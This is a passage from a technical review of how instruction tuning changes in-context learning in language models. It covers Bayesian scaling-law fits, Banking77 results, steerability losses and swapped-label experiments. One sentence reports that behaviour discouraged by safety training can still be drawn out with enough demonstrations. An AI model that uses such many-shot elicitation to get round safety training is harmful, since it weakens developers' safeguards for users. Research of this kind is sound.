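| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | no, but similar tasks were | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | no | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | no | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
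| GSM8K (school mathematics) | no | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | no | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On tasks it had been tuned on, the tuned model scored far higher than the base model with examples. On all six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, including two not shown here, the base model with examples scored 3 points higher on average. The two models usually struggled with the same tasks, and neither could track the shuffled objects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning extends what a base model can do with examples but doesn't create fundamentally new abilities.

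They also trained models to write their own examples before answering, and gave those examples to the base model. The base model's scores again correlated with the tuned models' scores. This fits the idea that an instruction can give a tuned model what demonstrations give a base model, although the researchers could not tell whether the tuned models used their own examples to answer.

A correlation across tasks is weak evidence about the cause, because some tasks are harder for almost any model. The study shows that examples can make up for a lack of tuning on unfamiliar tasks, but it can't show which model would learn more from the same examples, because it gave the ordinary tuned model no demonstrations. The tuning was also light, with one pass over 20,000 items and no reinforcement learning, so the conclusion about new abilities may not hold for current post-training.

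Han and Huang scored each item in a tuning dataset by how much it helped a model with related requests when used as a demonstration in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave better responses after tuning on the highest-scoring 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 than after tuning on all of it. This is only modest support for the idea that tuning and demonstrations convey the same information, because a method that selected items without using them as demonstrations did nearly as well.

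### What should happen with perfect formatting

Suppose a base model had every advantage of format, with a plain-text prompt, a separator that works well, numeric labels, and a program that picks the most probable permitted label. The competing explanations then lead to different predictions.

| If tuning mainly... | With perfect formatting, the base model should... |
| --- | --- |
| teaches a model to use demonstrations | still be well behind when it has to learn new labels, even in short prompts |
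| teaches the form of an answer | almost match the tuned model at every number of demonstrations |
| brings out existing abilities | start behind on familiar tasks and catch up as demonstrations show it what to do |
| improves the handling of long prompts | match the tuned model in short prompts and fall behind in long ones |

Yen and colleagues' test with numbered labels comes closest to these conditions, and there the tuned Llama led by only 4 to 7 points. A lead that small is much easier to explain by format or existing abilities than by a large difference in skill at using demonstrations.

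Yang and colleagues' exercises raised SmolLM2's accuracy with made-up labels by about 17 points on two of three datasets, which suggests how large such a difference could be. If Llama's tuning had taught the same skill to a base model that lacked it, the benefit should have been clearest with arbitrary numbers. Either the tuning included little practice of this kind, or the base Llama, which is larger than SmolLM2 and had far more pretraining, already had most of the skill.

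The tuned Llama's small remaining lead could mean that it learns better from demonstrations. The lead could also come partly from how the models format their answers, because Yen and colleagues let them write freely. Repeating the test with constrained decoding would separate the two explanations.

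## Whether tuning changes the starting point or the rate of learning

A tuned model could do better with demonstrations because it starts closer to the task, or because it learns more from each example. The benefit of starting closer shrinks as the prompt grows, while a model that learns faster needs fewer examples to reach any given level. Treating in-context learning as Bayesian updating makes this distinction precise and helps narrow down the possible reasons the base Llama was still 46 points behind after 5,390 demonstrations.

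### Demonstrations as evidence

In the Bayesian account, a model learns many tasks in pretraining and starts each prompt with a prior over them. Each demonstration then raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers the rest.

Suppose there are only two ways to label the bank's questions, by the bank's own rules or by the ordinary meaning of the label names. The label in a typical demonstration has a probability of 0.9 under the bank's rules and 0.6 under the ordinary meaning. By Bayes' rule, the demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the bank's rules by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

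If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the bank's rules, 17 demonstrations multiply them by about 985, which is slightly too little, and the 18th makes the bank's rules the more probable task. If the odds start at 10 to 1 against, 6 demonstrations are enough. The better starting odds save 12 demonstrations here, and would save about the same number if the bank's rules had to reach 99% probability.

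Higher learning efficiency divides the number of demonstrations needed, whereas a better prior subtracts a fixed number. If each demonstration counted as two, the model would need 9 demonstrations instead of 18 from the worse prior, and 3 instead of 6 from the better one.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for how a model's predictions improve with the number of demonstrations, *n*. It uses these quantities:

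- ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, and ρ⁻ is the prior probability of the alternative.
- P⁺ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to a correct example, and P⁻ is the probability that the alternative gives to the same example.
- K is the efficiency coefficient, which sets how much each demonstration counts.

Every demonstration multiplies the weight of the demonstrated task by P⁺ and the weight of the alternative by P⁻. After *n* demonstrations the weights are ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ and ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ. Dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities:

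$$\text{probability of the demonstrated task} = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^n}{\rho^+ (P^+)^n + \rho^- (P^-)^n}$$

Either task could apply, so the model's prediction for the next example averages P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by each task's probability given the examples so far. This multiplies each term in the numerator by one more factor of P⁺ or P⁻, raising the exponent from *n* to *n* + 1.

Real demonstrations vary in length and in how much they reveal, so the last step replaces *n* with K*n*. The average probability of the next correct example is then

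$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the formula describes average behaviour and ignores differences between prompts. For the bank example, with P⁺ = 0.9 and P⁻ = 0.6, it gives these probabilities:

| Demonstrations | 1,000 to 1 against, K = 1 | 10 to 1 against, K = 1 | 1,000 to 1 against, K = 2 |
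| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 0.603 | 0.760 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 0.616 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| 18 | 0.779 | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

With 10 demonstrations, the model with the better prior is far ahead of the one in the first column. By 30, the difference is almost gone because every column approaches the same ceiling, P⁺. Efficiency makes no difference at zero demonstrations because K*n* is zero whatever K is.

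The number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds is

$$n = \frac{\ln(\rho^-/\rho^+)}{K \, \ln(P^+/P^-)}$$

How fast a model learns therefore depends on K and on how clearly the examples distinguish the two tasks, so two models with the same K can learn at very different rates.

### Small models trained on synthetic text

Arora and colleagues first tested the law in a setting where they knew the true prior. They trained small GPT-2-style networks on text from five random processes, each used equally often, so the prior for each was one in five. Each test prompt joined short sequences from one process, and the score was the probability the network assigned to the correct last token of each sequence.

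Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the demonstrations. For the larger ones, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. Fitted efficiency rose with sequence length, which makes sense because a longer example contains more evidence.

The law was not clearly better than formulas with no Bayesian basis, such as a power law. When predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, the law had an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, compared with 6.2% for the power law, but the power law did slightly better when given the first 10%.

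Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on text from just one of the five processes. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that process, and larger networks needed more training before it shifted. But fine-tuning also lowered P⁺ for the other four processes, so it did more than change the starting point.

Preference training with DPO had broader effects, lowering P⁺ for every process, including the one it was supposed to favour. This is probably because DPO rewards only the difference between good and bad responses. The law's average error also rose, from about 3% before post-training to 7% after supervised fine-tuning and 9% after DPO, and the other formulas got worse by about as much. Arora and colleagues did not plot K for these experiments, so readers can't tell whether post-training changed the networks' efficiency.

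### The fits for base and tuned Llama

Arora and colleagues then fitted the law to seven tuned Llama and Gemma models, and compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. For behaviour that safety training discourages, tuning lowered the prior, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour out. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

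The fits for two ordinary tasks, CREAK and LogiQA, don't support such a simple conclusion. CREAK involves judging whether everyday statements are true or false, and LogiQA involves answering logical questions about a passage by choosing from four options.

| Task | Chance | K, base | K, tuned | P⁺, base | P⁺, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREAK | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
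| LogiQA | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The values differ most clearly in the ceiling. If tuning had changed only the prior, each pair would be about equal. According to these fits, the base model would not have risen much above chance on either task, however many demonstrations it was given.

K alone is a misleading measure of how fast a model learns, because the rate of learning is K ln(P⁺/P⁻). On CREAK, the base model has the higher K. But if the alternative task is guessing, so that P⁻ is 0.5 for both models, the rate is about 0.02 for the base model and 0.13 for the tuned one, so the tuned model would learn six times as fast. On LogiQA, the base model's K is far lower, but its P⁺ is slightly below chance, so there was almost no improvement from which to estimate a rate.

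The low ceilings may not reflect what the base model knew. Arora and colleagues note that its performance got worse with more demonstrations. Their formula's prediction can only move towards P⁺, so it cannot describe a falling curve, and the best fit to one is a nearly flat line with a low ceiling. The score was also the probability of the exact answer, so any probability a model gave to other words lowered its score. Yen and colleagues found that the same base model learned numbered labels well in prompts up to 16 times as long, so a general inability to learn from demonstrations is unlikely.

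### Whether real models update this way

Other formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one, so Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian. In most later tests, models responded to evidence in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount.

Coin flips allow an exact comparison because we can calculate what a Bayesian should expect after any series of heads and tails. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave such series to base and tuned models. All the models started with a bias towards heads but moved towards the coin's true rate as flips accumulated. The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

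But the models gave recent flips more weight. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor that shrinks the weight of every earlier flip each time a new one arrives. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.88 in the base version (a memory of about eight flips) and 0.47 in the tuned one (about two). For Mistral 7B, it rose with tuning from 0.69 (about three flips) to 0.91 (about eleven). Tuning therefore changed how these models used evidence, but not in a consistent direction. The discounts come from series in which the coin's bias changed halfway, which makes forgetting useful, so they are weak evidence of how far back a model can use labelled examples.

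The same study also tested prompts that state how often the coin lands on heads. The base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated rate. The tuned models adjusted more to it, particularly for coins that always land the same way. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told what share of them were. Base models adjusted their log-odds by 6% to 51% of the amount Bayes' rule requires, while the tuned versions adjusted by more than that amount in five of six model families. Both results fit the tuned Llama's 43% on the bank questions before any demonstrations, because a written instruction is a statement about which task to expect, and tuned models give such statements more weight.

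Some evidence also supports the simpler idea that post-training doesn't change how models update on evidence. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that further training of small transformers shifted their priors and made their predictions more extreme. When the more extreme predictions were corrected for, the networks responded to evidence much as before. But these were small networks on an artificial task, and their post-training was quite unlike Llama's.

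Other studies differ on the direction of the error. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), all the pretrained models changed their predictions less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models came closer to it. In *BayesBench* (2026), a test of seven open models, larger models sometimes changed their predictions too much. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, conclude that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a prompt.

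The size of such violations is hard to measure because a model's prior is unknown. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed 86 million short programs and calculated exactly what a Bayesian would infer about a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but on the harder tasks open models needed far more examples than the Bayesian calculation did. They also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, while the Bayesian calculation lost one for every nine. Ozelim and Zenil warn that this does not prove the models updated irrationally. The models may have started with different assumptions about which programs are likely, and the prompts did not include the assumptions used in the calculation.

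The law therefore works best as a rough guide to the shape of a learning curve. It is more reliable for ruling out explanations that are far off than for measuring how a particular model learns.

### Why a worse prior cannot explain the gap alone

If the base and tuned Llama differed only in their priors, the gap between them should have faded over thousands of demonstrations. It was still 46 points at 5,390. Suppose the base model started at a million to 1 against the right task and had not reached even odds by the end of the prompt. Each demonstration can then have raised the odds by no more than

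$$1{,}000{,}000^{1/5390} - 1 \approx 0.26\%$$

In other words, each demonstration would have told the base model almost nothing.

This limit is too strict if an example of one label contains no information about the other 76. The longest prompt had about 70 examples per label, and each could have raised the odds for its own label by up to 22%. But if the two models differed only in their priors, the tuned model's scores show that the evidence was stronger than that. It gained 25 points from its first 77 demonstrations, about one per label. If those multiplied the odds in favour of the right task by only 10, then 70 times as many would multiply them by 10⁷⁰, which would outweigh any realistic prior.

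The evidence may not add up so quickly, however. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of the Bayesian account in which later demonstrations count for less:

$$\text{log-odds after } N \text{ demonstrations} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional demonstrations lose value. The formula closely matched the average behaviour of tuned Llama 3.1 8B in tests that mostly used up to 128 demonstrations, including tests on financial news with rotated labels.

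If each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before, a worse prior adds more than a fixed number to the demonstrations needed. With α at 0.5 in the two-task example, reaching even odds would take 33 demonstrations from starting odds of 10 to 1 and 291 from 1,000 to 1, instead of 6 and 18. For the bank questions, 70 times as many demonstrations would provide only about 8.4 times as much evidence. If the first 77 multiplied the odds by 10, all 5,390 would multiply them by about 230 million. This makes the argument much weaker than a factor of 10⁷⁰ would, but a prior would still have to be extreme to outweigh the evidence, and yet not have stopped the same base model from learning arbitrary numbers as labels.

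These formulas describe the probability of the correct answer, but Upasani and colleagues measured accuracy. With 77 labels, a model can be right when it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2, provided no other label has a higher one. Raising that probability to 0.9 would not change its accuracy. The calculations above are therefore only good for orders of magnitude. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) avoids this problem by modelling task scores directly, using 12 Llama 2 models. But its formula depends on training compute and prompt length, so it cannot separate a better prior from faster learning.

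### What else could keep the base model behind

Invalid outputs would produce a lasting gap between base and tuned models without any difference in learning. They would appear in the law as a low ceiling, and more demonstrations would help only by making valid labels more common.

Poor use of long prompts is a weaker explanation for the gap between the Llama models. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers to predict points on a curve from earlier points, then compared them with the best possible Bayesian method. The transformers needed at most 10% more demonstrations than that method to reach modest accuracy, and about 45% more to reach their highest accuracy. This inefficiency is far too small to explain the gap.

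Joo and Klabjan also found that errors grew sharply once prompts were more than twice as long as those in training. Such an increase could be large enough to explain the gap, but Meta had trained the base Llama on texts as long as its full context window, and the gap was already widest at 385 demonstrations.

Low efficiency is the explanation closest to the one Upasani and colleagues give, since they write that alignment "strongly improves sample efficiency". Efficiency cannot explain the tuned model's 43% with no demonstrations, because it has no effect until there are demonstrations to learn from. At least some of the difference must therefore come from the prior or from how well each model could do the task. For efficiency to explain the rest, it would have to differ enormously between the models, because the tuned model did better with 77 demonstrations than the base model did with 70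 times as many.

Yen and colleagues' scores for the same two models suggest a much smaller difference. With numbered labels, the base model needed a 16K prompt to get close to the tuned model's score at 8K, and a 64K prompt to match its score at 16K. At 128K, it reached a score that the tuned model passed between 32K and 64K. The base model needed roughly two to four times as many demonstrations for the same result. The number of extra demonstrations it needed grew with prompt length, which would happen if the base model learned more slowly, or if each additional demonstration helped both models less than the one before.

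A two- to four-fold difference in efficiency is far smaller than a 70-fold one, though it would still matter to anyone paying for long prompts. If the difference is also two- to four-fold on the bank questions with their original labels, most of the 46-point gap must have another cause, and invalid outputs are the most likely one.

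## Tasks on which tuned models learn less from demonstrations

The tuned Llama 3.1 8B beat its base version by 4 to more than 40 points at classifying texts, but tuning makes models worse at some other tasks. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave base and tuned models demonstrations of one person's opinions or of draws from a random process. The tuned models often predicted the next item less accurately than the base models. The researchers argue that tuning preserves one use of demonstrations but damages another, in-context steerability.

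### Eliciting an ability and steering to a new pattern

Suppose a prompt asks about film reviews:

```
Description: Is the film review positive or negative?
Input: Two hours of my life I will never get back.
Output: negative
Input: I left the cinema grinning.
Output:
```

A capable model can work out that the answer is "positive" without examples. The demonstration only shows what the task is and how to write the answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation, which is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

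A prompt with one viewer's ratings works differently:

```
Description: Ratings that one viewer gave to films, from 1 to 5
Input: a superhero blockbuster
Output: 1
Input: a slow family drama
Output: 5
Input: a car-chase thriller
Output: 2
Input: another superhero blockbuster
Output:
```

If most people like superhero films, general knowledge suggests a 4, but this viewer's record suggests a 1 or a 2. The model has to override its prior with the record. It should also give other ratings some probability, because three films are little evidence of someone's taste. In-context steerability therefore requires well-calibrated probabilities as well as an accurate top prediction.

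### Results on Spectrum Suite

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks involve predicting one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements of offensive language. Others involve flips of a biased coin or draws from a normal distribution. They tested the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

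The comparison favored the tuned models, because base models got one plain-text prompt while each tuned model got the best of three prompts, two of them in chat format. Llama did best with plain text. Gemma and Qwen did best with a long instruction that told them to imitate the process behind the examples, including any randomness.

The table counts the statistically significant differences. Loss measures how little probability a model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better.

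| Tasks and measure | Comparisons | Tuned worse | No clear difference | Tuned better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering, loss on fixed answers, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, loss on fixed answers, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Steering, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General capability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published accuracy counts add up to 75 and 23, each one short of its stated total, but this hardly matters. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would make tuning look harmful in about two of the 76 comparisons, far fewer than the 35 reported. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune chat models for.

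The general capability tasks came from eight familiar benchmarks, including exam questions and film-review sentiment. Tuned models usually matched or beat base models on these tasks with the same kinds of prompt, so a general inability to use demonstrations can't explain why they did worse on the steering tasks.

### Accuracy and loss

The damage is much clearer in loss than in accuracy. Suppose a coin lands on heads two times in three. One model gives heads a probability of 0.67 and another gives it 0.95. Both predict heads every time, so their accuracy is the same, but their average losses are

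$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 0.67 - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 0.33 \approx 0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 0.95 - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 0.05 \approx 1.03$$

The second model does worse because it gives so little probability to tails.

The same thing happened with real people's answers. The table covers the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and the number game, a psychology experiment in which people judge whether a number belongs with a given set of numbers.

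| Task | Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey | Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| World Values Survey | Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| World Values Survey | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Number game | Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| Number game | Qwen3 14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
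| Number game | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

On the survey, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than 2 points. But the tuned model's loss was 4.10, which means it typically gave the respondent's actual answer a probability of 1.7%, compared with 22% for the base model. On the number game, all three tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, but loss rose sharply for two of them.

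Sorensen and colleagues report accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks, which gives 15 comparisons. Tuning lowered accuracy in nine and raised it in six, and the change was less than 3 points in 11 of the 15. On these tasks, tuning does little harm for someone who only needs the most likely answer, but a lot for someone who needs to know how likely each answer is.

Other studies that did not focus on demonstrations found similar patterns. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models match survey results better on questions where people disagree, while tuned models match them better where people agree. According to *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), tuning typically raises a model's perplexity on human Reddit conversations by 50% to 100%.

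Tuning raised Llama's loss much less than the other two models'. This limits how much the study can help settle the dispute about Banking77, because Upasani and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B.

Sorensen and colleagues also limited each sequence to 1,024 tokens, enough for 2 to 55 examples on the held-out tasks they tabulate. A sequence of that length would hold about 40 bank questions with their labels, or roughly one for every two intents. The study doesn't show how the models would compare if given thousands of demonstrations.

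The scores also don't measure how much each model learned, because Sorensen and colleagues averaged results over different numbers of demonstrations. A tuned model could score lower because it started further from the right answer or because it gained less from each example. At least part of the deficit existed before the models saw any demonstrations. Sorensen and colleagues compared the models' predictions without demonstrations to how people in different countries had answered survey questions. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, tuning raised Gemma's error from 0.094 to 0.270 and Llama's from 0.108 to 0.163.

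### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found a similar split in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). In one test, they swapped the demonstrations' labels, so that praise was labelled "negative" and complaints "positive". In the other, they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relation to the task.

The comparison covered three sizes of Google's PaLM, a base model, and their tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and each dataset supplied 100 test questions.

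Instruction tuning helped models learn from demonstrations with meaningless labels. The smallest Flan-PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM of the same size and nearly as high as a base model with 62 billion.

Instruction tuning made the models less likely to follow demonstrations with swapped labels. The test questions kept their correct labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score near 0%, and one that ignored them would score as high as usual. Base PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. No Flan-PaLM model fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning had improved the ability to learn a mapping from examples, but had strengthened the influence of the labels' ordinary meaning even more.

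A plausible reason is that the demonstrations in Flan-PaLM's tuning data used ordinary words as labels, in their ordinary sense. A model could therefore do well in training by relying on the label names, without checking how the examples used them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow swapped labels, even though the tuning data contained no examples of these.

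Some tuned models do follow swapped labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's tuned models, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it followed the demonstrations more closely than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with base GPT-3 because they could not establish that tuning was the only difference. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) used 16 demonstrations and found that larger Llama models followed swapped labels more than smaller ones, in both the original and chat versions. Tuning is therefore only one factor in whether a model can override the meaning of a label.

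### The same test on Llama 3.1 8B

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swapped-label test on newer models, including both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions got the same prompts, which contained an instruction and up to eight demonstrations. In tasks with more than two labels, each label changed to the next in a cycle, so "world" news became "sports" and "sports" became "business". The table shows accuracy on the true labels with eight demonstrations, so a lower score in the changed columns can mean that a model followed the demonstrations more.

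| Dataset | Base, normal labels | Base, changed labels | Tuned, normal labels | Tuned, changed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (film-review sentiment) | 92.2% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 77.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 71.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
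| SNLI (inference) | 70.4% | 54.8% | 74.8% | 53.9% |
| MNLI (inference) | 71.3% | 57.4% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| AG News (topic) | 87.9% | 38.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Average | 79.7% | 47.2% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

The two versions did equally well on average with normal labels, but the base model's accuracy fell further when the labels changed. The first five datasets have only two labels, so every wrong answer under the true labels matches the changed label. On those datasets, the base model followed the demonstrations in 54% of its answers and the tuned model in 47%, and the base model's rate was higher on four of the five. This agrees with the PaLM result, though the difference is smaller.

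Krishna Kumar draws a much stronger conclusion, that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels at all. The evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every test. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the changed one. The two always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly.

The models still seemed to be adapting when the test stopped. Between four and eight demonstrations on SST-2, the base model's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 37.4% and the tuned model's from 68.6% to 47.4%. Longer prompts might have brought both much closer to zero.

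### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three reasons why tuning might reduce steerability. It may create priors that demonstrations can't easily override, it may optimise too heavily for tasks with one right answer, or it may overfit to particular benchmarks. They did not test any of these directly.

In a side experiment relevant to the idea about single right answers, they trained base models on about 3,900 sequences of solved examples, either from general capability tasks, which have single right answers, or from steering tasks. The two sets led to almost the same accuracy and loss on new steering tasks. However, models trained on the capability tasks matched the true distributions less well when the prompt contained no examples. A small amount of training on single-answer tasks evidently does not damage steerability, but developers tune their models on far more data and with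 other methods.

Strong priors are easy to explain mathematically. Reinforcement learning and preference training usually maximise a reward while penalising departures from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the known solution, which implies for any two answers *a* and *b* that

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} \times e^{\beta (r_a - r_b)}$$

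Here π is the probability a model gives to an answer, *r* is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 30. The trained model is then *e*³, or about 20, times as likely to produce the answer with the higher reward.

Demonstrations can reverse such a preference. If each one had as much effect as in the earlier two-task bank example, eight would be enough, so a tuned model with a strong prior should trail the base model only in short prompts.

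Training can also impair models in ways that a stronger prior doesn't explain. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. With more training, the models increasingly gave the trained answer even when the prompt asked for the opposite view. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which answer expressed the requested view.

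Further fine-tuning on that identification task alone restored much of the steerability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged, so a strong preference and a loss of steerability must be partly separate effects. The experiment steered the models with written instructions and used training far more one-sided than a developer would use. It therefore shows what tuning can do, but doesn't establish that Llama's tuning had the same effect.

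A tuned model may also give too much probability to one answer even when the prompt states the right probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A all 200 times but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, adding demonstrations reduced the average error only from 0.52 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, while having the model describe the distribution reduced it to 0.03.

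Jang and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three open models. From the base to the tuned version, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. This suggests that part of the loss on steering tasks comes from how a tuned model turns what it has inferred into probabilities. If so, the high loss on the World Values Survey would exaggerate how much less the tuned models had learned about each respondent.

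Tuning data might also teach a model to give too little weight to the prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on earlier context, and proposes this as one reason tuned models use context less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention model to study how fine-tuning on one task changes the weights that process demonstrations. It measures the effect on an opposite task with unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error could not come from a prior that more demonstrations would outweigh.

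### How far this conflicts with the Banking77 result

Success on the bank questions depends mostly on recognising self-explanatory labels and writing them correctly, abilities that tuning leaves intact or improves. The tuned Llama's large lead therefore fits the general capability results, where tuned models matched or beat base models in 21 of 24 comparisons.

Part of the task requires something like steering, because a model has to follow the dataset's distinctions between overlapping intents even where it would otherwise pick a different label. But these distinctions refine the ordinary meaning of the labels and seldom contradict it. The tuned Llama still gained a lot from demonstrations, so tuning had not prevented it from learning many of these distinctions.

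Tuned models still did better than base models when the labels had no meaning. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" as labels, and the tuned Llama did slightly better than the base Llama with Yen and colleagues' numbered labels. But base models did better when labels contradicted their usual meaning, or when the task was to give realistic probabilities for answers that vary from person to person.

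Krishna Kumar's results support the suspicion that invalid answers account for much of the base model's low score on Banking77. The accuracy figures exclude answers that matched no permitted label, and with normal labels the two Llama versions tied at about 79%. However, those datasets had only two to four labels, which makes them much easier than Banking77.

### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would run the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 with three kinds of label: the original names, random numbers, and the original names reassigned to different intents. With reassigned names, "card lost" might label every query about a failed top-up. Prompts would contain from 0 to 3,850 demonstrations, and each model would use constrained decoding and its best format. Because tuning affected Llama least, the test should also include the Gemma and Qwen pairs.

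Using 77 labels would remove an ambiguity in the earlier two-label experiments, where a score of 50% can mean that a model followed the demonstrations half the time or that it was guessing. A guess among 77 labels rarely matches either the label's new meaning or its ordinary one, so experimenters could count how often each model followed the demonstrations, kept to the ordinary meaning, or did neither.

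| Result with reassigned names | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The tuned model trails in short prompts and catches up in long ones | tuning strengthened the prior |
| The tuned model still trails with 3,850 demonstrations, but not with numbered labels | tuning reduced the ability to override label meanings |
| The tuned model trails with numbered labels too | tuning reduced learning from demonstrations in general |
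| The tuned model leads at every length | the earlier results do not extend to this model and task |

Existing evidence doesn't settle which result to expect. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that models followed flipped labels much better than chance but stayed less certain than with normal labels, even in the longest prompts their context windows allowed. In Agarwal and colleagues' test with rotated labels, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a tuned model with a far longer window, came close to its normal accuracy.

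A second test should cover tasks with no single right answer, since reassigned bank labels still have one. Experimenters could take people who answered hundreds of survey questions, put 10, 100 and then several hundred of each person's answers in the prompt, and report accuracy and loss separately at each length. Subtracting each model's score without demonstrations from its score with them would show how much it learned from the examples. To keep overconfidence from distorting the comparison, they could first rescale each model's probabilities using answers from a separate set of people. If the tuned models still gained less after rescaling, tuning would have reduced what they learn about a person from the prompt.

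## Changing how much or what kind of tuning a model gets

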